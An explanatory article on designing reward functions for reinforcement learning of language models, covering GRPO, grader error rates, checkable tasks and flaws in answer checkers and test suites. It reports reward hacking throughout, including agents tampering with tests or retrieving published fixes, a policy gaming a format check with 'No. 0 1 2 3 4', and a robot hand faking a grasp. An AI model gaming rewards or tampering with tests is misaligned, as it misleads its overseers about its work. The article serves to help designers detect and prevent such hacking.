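# Programmatic and Learned Reward Functions: Choosing Between Them and Anticipating Reward Hacking

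## How a reward trains a model and how it can be gamed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Video games already have a score, but tasks like writing programs, proofs or medical advice don't, so developers who train language models to do them have to build one. They can write code that checks the output, which gives a programmatic reward, or have a second model judge it, which gives a learned reward. Both are proxies for what the developers care about, and a model can sometimes raise its score without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

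### One task, eight attempts

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and running it samples one of them. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the working, the final answer and any use of tools. In Lambert's example, the policy puts its final answer inside a box command from mathematical typesetting, and a line or two of code extracts the number and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A grader is anything that turns a rollout into a reward, and a checker is a grader made of code, like this one.

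That 1 or 0 is the proxy reward, the one training uses. The intended reward is the one the designer would give with full knowledge of what the policy did. For this task the two nearly always agree. But if a looser checker searched the whole output for the characters "77", a rollout that lists every whole number from 1 to 100 would be an exploit, because it would earn a proxy reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0.

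*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, points out that the intended reward is partly the designer's choice. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right number, a rollout that reaches 77 through two arithmetic errors that cancel out doesn't deserve its reward either.

Training then has to turn rewards into changes in the policy. The method that most of the recent work on language models uses is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts, grades them all, and computes for each one an advantage, which measures how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's spread $s$:

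$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Take eight rollouts on the primes question, six of them right. The average reward is 0.75 and the spread is about 0.46, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.25/0.46, or about 0.54, and each of the two wrong ones about −1.62. Now take a harder question where only one rollout in eight earns the reward. The average drops to 0.125 and the spread to about 0.35. The lone success gets an advantage of about 2.47, and the seven failures get −0.35 each. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. Some write-ups divide by $G$, which gives 2.65 and 0.58 for the two successes. Nothing below depends on the choice.)

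Lambert, in *Lecture 3* of the accompanying course, describes the update as the product of two factors: the direction in which to change the model's weights to make an action more likely, and a number for how good the outcome was. In GRPO, that number is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens (word fragments) more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. When the grader scores only the finished output, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour on the way to a right answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

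GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways. It clips the update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself (the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift). Lambert notes that developers who train against code checks often reduce or drop the penalty because they regard the reward as ground truth that leaves less to exploit. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the checker is accurate.

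A rollout's advantage does not depend on why it earned its reward. If the list of numbers from 1 to 100 is rewarded in a group where the other seven rollouts fail, its advantage is 2.47, more than four times that of each honest answer in the group with six right. A single exploit therefore gets the most weight on prompts where the policy can hardly do the task. Gupta and Joshi make the same point more generally, observing that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

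The weight on one rollout isn't the size of the whole update, though. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ rollouts earn a 1, the update for that prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the rewarded rollouts more likely and $\bar s_-$ the same for the unrewarded ones. For a group of eight the factor in front is 0.33 with one success, 0.43 with six, and peaks at 0.50 with four. So a lone success changes the policy somewhat less than an even split would (other things equal), but the whole of the upward push lands on one rollout.

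The factor is zero when all eight rollouts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. If each of $G$ rollouts earns the reward with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate and eight rollouts, that is about two groups in three. Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset.

An exploit that the policy produces once in a thousand rollouts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, so training may run for a long time before it can reinforce the exploit. Once every rollout in every group uses the exploit, all the advantages are zero, and the reward no longer changes the policy, even to undo the exploit.

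### Three kinds of reward

Everything above works the same way whatever produces the reward. Three kinds matter here.

The first is code. Besides matching answers, a checker can run a program against tests. Lambert's example asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, with a reward of 1 if all three results are right. (A function that returned 55 for the input 10 and otherwise handed back its own input would pass.)

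A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs. It learns to do this from choices that people or AI systems have made between pairs of outputs. Developers use a reward model when a prompt has no definite right answer. For example, if the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, the reward should reflect how clear and helpful the explanation is.

A judge is a language model that reads an output and grades it in words or with a verdict. It often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "mentions the main side effect". The designer writes the criteria, and the judge decides whether the output meets each one.

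### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A false positive is a bad output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. On the primes question, the list from 1 to 100 is a false positive for the lazy checker. A rollout that boxes "seventy-seven" in words is a false negative for the strict one. Suppose a checker grades 1,000 rollouts, of which 400 are right:

| | Checker gives the reward | Checker withholds it | Total |
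|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 360 | 40 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Wrong answer | 30 (false positives) | 570 | 600 |

The false negative rate is the share of good outputs that the checker rejects, 40 out of 400 or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, 30 out of 600 or 5%. The share of rewards that go to bad outputs is 30 out of 390, about 8%, and it also depends on how many outputs are good. On a much harder problem, with only 20 right answers in 1,000, a checker with the same two error rates would reward 18 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so the policy would learn mostly from wrong answers.

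Reward models score outputs on a continuous scale, so they don't accept or reject outputs unless someone sets a threshold. Their equivalent of a wrong acceptance or rejection is scoring a worse output above a better one.

### A boat race and a robot hand

Both programmatic and learned rewards had produced well-known failures before anyone trained language models this way at scale. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would track that goal well enough. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats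 and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The scoring code had no bug. It counted targets correctly, and the mistake lay in taking that count as a measure of racing.

One response is to learn the reward from people instead of writing it by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to assign rewards whose sum over each clip predicted the person's choices, and the agent trained to maximize those rewards while the person kept making new comparisons. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. In its announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI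 said its researchers had spent two hours writing a backflip reward in code and got a less elegant flip.

The announcement also reports a failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw the scene through a single camera, and the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved of what looked like a grasp, and the reward model learned to reward it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

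A learned reward can fail even when its evaluators make no mistakes. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a program that made every comparison using the game's true score, but they collected comparisons only at the start of training. On Pong, the table-tennis game, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Its policy had moved on to behaviour that the early comparisons didn't cover, where the learned reward captured only part of the true one.

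### When a proxy can't be hacked

The cases above are anecdotes, and one might hope that a careful designer could find a proxy that is simpler than the intended reward and still safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

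$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and an intended reward are hackable if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the intended one. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. A pair is always unhackable when one of the functions is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same reward, or when the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. The remaining question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

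Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, since it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot always does the same thing. If the robot can act at random, this proxy becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom gets a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of 2. One that cleans all three rooms nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing averages a proxy reward of 1.8 and a true value of 2.7, so the proxy ranks the worse robot first.

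Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over the set of all stochastic policies, if neither the proxy nor the intended reward is trivial, the pair is unhackable only if the two are equivalent. A policy's average reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of how often the policy takes that action there times the reward for doing so. In the space of these frequencies, each reward function's total therefore rises fastest in one direction. Unless the two functions share that direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and when policies can vary freely, some policy produces that change. Considering only policies that are already nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because that set still leaves room to change the frequencies in every direction.

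For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor hackable, provided the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original statement of this result lacked that small condition. A language model falls between the two results. Its weights vary continuously, so the set of policies it can reach isn't finite in any useful sense, but a fixed number of weights can reach only a small subset of all conceivable policies. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give examples where such a proxy exists and examples where it doesn't, but no general rule.

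The theorem should worry someone about to train a model less than it might at first. It proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss would be large enough to notice. The definition also counts harmless pairs, in which a policy with a low proxy reward happens to be excellent by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

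The theorem is least useful for limited optimization, which is what every real training run does. In earlier experiments, the proxy and intended rewards rose together for a time, then the intended reward collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. A run that stopped before the collapse would leave a better policy than it started with, even though the proxy is hackable by definition. The theorem can't be used to predict when that collapse will begin. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization. They conclude that, in practice, developers have to restrict the policies a model can reach or control how hard they optimize. The KL penalty is one attempt to control optimization.

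## Deciding whether code can check the task

Before any training, a designer can settle most of the choice between a code check and a judged reward by asking five questions about the task, in this order:

1. Do competent people agree on which outputs are correct?
2. Can a program tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, given only the output or the final state of the environment?
3. Can anyone write a bad output that passes the check, or a good one that fails it?
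4. Is the check cheap enough to run on every rollout?
5. Does the check cover everything the designer wants, or only part of it?

If experts disagree about what counts as correct, a program has nothing definite to check. If they agree but no program can test for it, the reward needs a judge or a reward model. A slow or exploitable check can often be fixed, and a check that covers only part of what the designer wants can still supply part of the reward.

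### Asking the questions

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a training service the company is winding down, suggests having several qualified experts do the task independently, with the same instructions and information as the model. If their answers don't converge, the task may be too ambiguous and need rewording. Requiring the same answer is stricter than necessary, though, since programmers who would each fix a bug differently can still agree on which fixes work. Lambert recalls that "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" was nearly named after "ground truth" instead. "Verifiable" is the broader term because it also covers code and formatting instructions, where many outputs are right and a function can check any of them.

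A program can replace the experts only if it has something to check against. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) compares how hard tasks are to solve with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that can be proposed in one sentence takes years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can grade a competition math problem with an answer key, and good enough tests can check code without anyone having to read it.

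Code can compute a score without checking whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's *Graders* offers text-similarity measures, which score how close an output is to a reference answer. *RLAR* (2026), a system in which an agent either writes a checker for a task or downloads a reward model, uses measures of this kind for translation. But "the patient has no history of asthma" and "the patient has a history of asthma" are nearly the same string, so these measures can give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference.

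The final state can also leave out something the designer cares about. Tests on a repaired program give the same result whether the model diagnosed the bug or found the original fix online.

The best way to find bad outputs that pass the check is to try to write some, starting with the laziest, such as blind guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses blindly earns the reward a quarter of the time, and 90% of groups of eight guesses include at least one correct answer. OpenAI advises making such questions open-ended or splitting the options more finely. Guessing can still earn part of the reward in OpenAI's own worked example, where the model labels a security question "yes", "no" or "needs review". A blind guess is right a third of the time, but the label determines only half of the reward, and the other half comes from a judged score for the written explanation.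 To find good outputs that fail, the designer can run the check on correct answers from several people and models.

The time each check takes matters because a training run can require millions of them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each. That is about 5.3 million rollouts. If comparing two numbers takes a millisecond, checking them all takes an hour and a half. If each check took two minutes, the limit OpenAI set for graders written in Python, checking them all would take about 20 years of machine time. Splitting the work across many machines shortens the wait, but the machines cost money. DeepSeek gives slow evaluation as the reason it did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 was not much better than the earlier DeepSeek-V3.

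### What a good check needs

Wei's list of what makes a task trainable overlaps with these questions. He names five properties:

- everyone agrees on what good solutions are;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result correlates tightly with quality;
- the reward can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

From these he concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the "verifier's law". His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so it can't show that AI solved these benchmarks because they were easy to check.

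A model can learn from pass/fail rewards alone, so ranking is useful but not essential. OpenAI also recommends smooth scores, and Lambert mentions setups that give partial credit for the share of tests passed. A model learns nothing from a pass/fail reward when all eight rollouts in a group fail, so partial credit helps by separating the better failures from the worse ones. But it also rewards code that does none of the required computation. A Fibonacci function that returns its input passes two of the three tests in Lambert's example, so it would earn two thirds of the reward.

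*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes graders by three qualities. Scalability is whether a grader can efficiently produce as many rewards as training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent the reward reflects. Robustness is whether the reward stays faithful on unusual and adversarial outputs, including those of a policy that is learning to score well. Wei's list has no equivalent of robustness. A check can correlate closely with quality on a model's current outputs but stop doing so once training pushes the model toward whatever passes.

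The team argues that most existing graders achieve only two of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what is intended. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a model can exploit them as it improves. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but don't scale. At five minutes a rollout, they would need more than 200 working years to grade a run as long as R1-Zero's.

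This is a rule of thumb from work on coding agents, and the labels are relative. The team's own agents sometimes tampered with tests or retrieved published fixes, so unit tests are robust mainly by comparison with judges. People aren't always robust either, and were fooled by the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. An answer matcher for competition math comes close to having all three qualities, if the designer only wants the right number.

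### Five tasks

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to solve math problems with whole-number answers, fix bugs in a software repository, answer questions under a formatting constraint such as "include exactly five numbers", summarize a patient's medical record for the next doctor, and write short stories. Running the tests for a bug fix can take minutes per rollout, but the other code checks below would each take well under a second.

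| Task | Do experts agree? | What code can check | A bad output that passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number answer | Yes | The number matches the key | The right number after faulty working | Fully checkable |
| Bug fix | On whether the bug is gone, less on whether the patch is good | The tests pass | A patch that handles only the tests' inputs | Partly checkable |
| Format constraint | On the constraint, less on the answer | The constraint holds | Five numbers and no answer | Partly checkable |
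| Medical summary | On most facts, less on what to include | Length, headings, drug names | A complete drug list that omits why the patient was admitted | Needs judgment |
| Short story | No | Length, required words | A thousand words of filler | Needs judgment |

The whole-number task drops to partly checkable if the designer also wants sound working.

The format constraint looks just as easy, but it is the most likely to mislead a designer who skips the last question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) used a benchmark that adds constraints to ordinary requests and checks only the constraints. Given one request without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation that language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which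 passed the check but was rated 2.00.

They also trained models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the checker's reward. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, while judged quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Bayes' rule makes the omission precise. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

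The last term is the same for every response. The first term measures how well the response meets the constraint, which the checker approximates. The second measures how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone, and the checker's reward leaves it out. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded that plausibility directly, using the model's own probabilities from before training, the policy learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict. They got better results by giving a small bonus within a plausible range and no reward above it. Quality then held at 4.59 without a judge in training, but constraint satisfaction reached only 35, which lost more than half of the gain.

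For the medical summary, code can confirm that every drug in the record appears in the summary and that every number in the summary appears in the record. It can't decide whether a ten-year-old fracture belongs in the summary. A judge with a rubric can try, but the rubric has to be right. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests machine-generated rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. In one medical case, the evidence included no trials on preventing infection and no probability. Under the rubric, an answer that treated this gap as a probability of zero scored higher than one that stayed faithful to the evidence.

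Readers disagree about which short stories are good, so any reward for a story, including a score from a learned judge, reflects someone's taste. The designer has to decide whose taste to use.

### Recasting a task so that code can check it

A designer can change the task instead of the grader, most simply by asking for something with a short answer. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" needs a reader to grade the response, but code can grade "How many primes are below 100?" by comparing the response with 25. A model trained on the second question gets no direct training in writing proofs. OpenAI (2025) does something similar in a guide to training a model to predict outcomes from doctor–patient transcripts, using problems with verifiable answers. A model could become good at this without learning to write the summary that a colleague needs.

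Bug fixes are usually checked with hidden tests. The Qwen Team starts with a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that refers to a written bug report and that the maintainers have accepted. An automated pipeline separates the fix from its tests and restores the code to its state before the fix. It then confirms that the tests fail on the broken code and pass with the fix applied. The model gets the bug report and the broken code, and earns the reward if its patch passes the tests.

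This procedure shows that the tests distinguish the broken code from the maintainers' version, but not how they treat any other patch. The team found tests that require a misspelling in the expected output, tests of behavior unrelated to the report, and reports that refer to private Slack discussions. The recasting loses whatever the maintainers knew but never wrote down, as well as qualities that tests don't measure. Partly to capture those qualities, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a judge when selecting training examples for software agents. It reports that this encouraged desirable habits and improved results on held-out tasks.

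Simulators suit tasks where an output's value depends on its effects. To train a model to write heating controllers, a developer could run each controller in a simulated building for a simulated year and compute the reward from the fuel burned and the hours below 19 degrees. The reward omits whatever the simulation omits, such as tenants opening windows, and the policy can learn to rely on errors in the simulated physics.

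Formal proof is the strictest way to recast a task so that code can check it. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This rejects faulty working, which answer matching can accept. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose someone translating a problem into Lean mistakenly writes the condition "n is greater than 5 and less than 3". No number meets it, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and a trivial proof earns the full reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found vacuous statements like this, along with others that nobody could prove.

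Recasting a task still requires someone to judge whether the translation is right, just as someone has to judge whether hidden tests match the bug report. But the designer makes that judgment once per problem instead of once per rollout, and before training can lead the policy to exploit errors in it.

### Why reasoning models used rules, and what has changed

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published training recipe, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It kept the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were math problems with answer keys and requests with formatting constraints. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the code check alone did better than the check combined with a reward model's scores, which seemed to add noise.

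That result comes from a task where the check covers nearly everything the designer wants, so it's weak evidence about other tasks. The gains were also modest. The final 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and the 70-billion-parameter one stayed at 93.5%. *Tulu 3* reported over-optimization on prompts with constraints two years before Yoon and colleagues measured the loss of quality.

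DeepSeek's reasons had more to do with scale. For R1-Zero, it rewarded a correct final answer and the required format, and used no neural reward model. It had observed that policies hack neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward models takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

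For R1 itself, DeepSeek did use reward models on general requests, where rules couldn't assess helpfulness or harm. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with labeled responses. But DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward model is hard to build, it relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

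Since then, developers have extended code checks to more tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes verifiable rewards for code and general domains as well as math. Learned rewards have changed more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check and dropping reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are harder to check, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a model that grades its own outputs may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

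Some developers now also use rubrics on tasks that code can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, describes math rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

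## How answer checkers and test suites make mistakes

Answer checkers and test suites are the most common graders made of code. The usual mistake of an answer checker is to reject a correct answer written in a form it doesn't recognize, while that of a test suite is to accept a wrong program, because it runs the program on only a few inputs. Both have exceptions, and the tests used for bug fixes often make both kinds of mistake.

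### Extract, normalize, compare

An answer checker can make a mistake at any of its three steps. It extracts the final answer from the rollout, normalizes it by removing differences in notation that don't affect the meaning, and compares the result with a reference answer.

Suppose that on the primes question the policy boxes the correct answer, 77, then counts 1 as a prime and boxes 78 as its final answer. A checker that reads the last box rejects the rollout, but one that reads the first box, or accepts a match in any box, rewards it. If a match in any box counts, a policy could also box several guesses. A checker that ignores boxes and takes the last number in the output can reject a correct answer. Given "The sum is 77, from adding 8 primes", it reads the answer as 8. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

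Normalization strips spaces, dollar signs and final punctuation, and converts different commands for the same fraction into one. If a checker doesn't remove the final full stop, "1/2." won't match "1/2".

A checker can compare answers as text, as numbers or as algebraic expressions. A text comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Converting both to decimals fixes that, but accepting 0.333 for 1/3 requires a tolerance, which can also let in wrong answers. Algebra software can confirm that two formulas are equal, but some equivalences depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an acute angle. The reference answer was π/4, and the checker rejected the model's answer of 45°.

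### Reliable when they accept, less so when they reject

Precision and recall summarize a checker's mistakes. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, or 1 minus the false negative rate. The checker in the earlier table of 1,000 rollouts had a precision of 92% and a recall of 90%.

Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of three widely used rule-based checkers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, generated responses with several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. On responses from the strongest of these models, the checkers' precision was at least 0.99, but their average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, so 7 to 14 of every 100 correct answers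 would have received no reward. On a general-science dataset that includes physics and finance, where answers take more varied forms, precision was still at least 0.98, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving problems with more complicated answers. A checker that does well on the policy's outputs before training may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

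Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that found 38.5% of them were correct. This figure differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected. In the earlier table, the false negative rate is 10%, but the 40 correct responses that were rejected make up about 7% of the 610 rejections.

### Test cases with known verdicts

Measuring recall on real outputs requires someone to decide which outputs are right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by constructing answers already known to be right or wrong. A reference answer is still right after a full stop is added or 1/2 is rewritten as 2/4, so a checker that rejects it has produced a false negative. If the checker accepts the reference answer plus 1, that is a false positive. The whole audit runs on CPUs.

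Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, scoring each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of them were different settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

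In Math-Verify's default setting, 93% of the failures came from trivial issues with whitespace and punctuation. For example, Math-Verify accepted one half written as a typeset fraction but rejected the same fraction when it was followed by a full stop or a line break.

These percentages depend on which rewrites Xin chose, and real models don't produce those rewrites in equal proportions. Math-Verify accepted 88% to 95% of the correct math answers in Huang and colleagues' data, well above the 79.9% Xin found for its default setting. Xin's audit is better for locating faults than for predicting how many rewards a training run will lose.

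It also found a false positive that doesn't show up in an average. One checker tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted them all from 10,000 up, because its numerical comparison allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. For a reference of 1,234,567, the same rule would accept any whole number within 123. A policy trained on counting problems with large answers could earn full reward for a close estimate, so whole-number answers need an exact comparison.

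The same checker crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites but judged all the others correctly. If the training code gives these cases zero reward, they are also false negatives, but fixing them requires changing the parser rather than the comparison.

### Why tests accept wrong programs

A reference answer settles what a math problem's result should be. A test settles what a program should do on one input, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can test. If a wrong program fails on a fraction $q$ of inputs and someone draws $n$ test inputs at random, the program passes all of them with probability

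$$(1-q)^n$$

A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes three random tests 86% of the time, and 105 random tests about 0.5% of the time. Programmers choose their tests deliberately, and good programmers include awkward cases, but bugs survive on inputs that nobody thought to try.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes an incorrect program that passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed the original tests because the elements happened to come out sorted anyway, but when both lists were 6, 8, 1, they came out in the wrong order.

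Liu and colleagues looked for such cases by having ChatGPT write difficult inputs, altering them automatically to make many more, and comparing each program's output with that of a reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. The largest drop in measured success rates across 26 models ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Some rankings also changed, and two open models overtook ChatGPT.

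The extended tests also have faults. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used MBPP, a similar benchmark with about three tests per problem, and an extended version with about 105. Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained a small model on the original tests and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Only about 48% were definitely wrong (interval 36% to 61%). Most of the rest failed for other reasons, including extra tests that rejected correct code, inputs the problem didn't allow, and time limits.

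The original tests can be wrong too. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an MBPP problem where the task is to check whether every dictionary in a list is empty. One test requires the answer "true" for a list whose first item contains the numbers 1 and 2. The other tests are so weak that a wrong solution passes them all.

Larger programs leave more room for tests to miss cases. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, each with hidden tests from the change that originally resolved it. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that passed these tests. They wrote new tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject those that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the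 agents' patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one task, the agent had to pass a database password through an environment variable, which must be a string. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a numeric password. Whether those patches are wrong is debatable, since the request was to restructure the code and the request's summary doesn't mention numeric passwords.

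Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study that found 7.8% of passing patches incorrect, and another in which 12.75% of an agent's patches were wrong but passed. The agents and methods differ, so these figures don't show a trend, but they suggest that the measured share of wrong patches depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are checked. All the figures come from agents trying to solve the task, not from attackers searching for weak tests.

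### Why tests also reject correct fixes

Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the original fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the results above, and call this a false negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the rate is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, which remains unknown. Excluding the 53 tasks would reduce the rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2%.

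The benchmark's original tests have the same problem. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description left out. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs.

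The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks selected for being hard, where flawed tests are likely to be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The audit did not review 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 tasks by giving two language models each task's description and tests and asking whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks as having overly strict tests, and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. On tasks where it was already known whether the tests were too strict, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the others.

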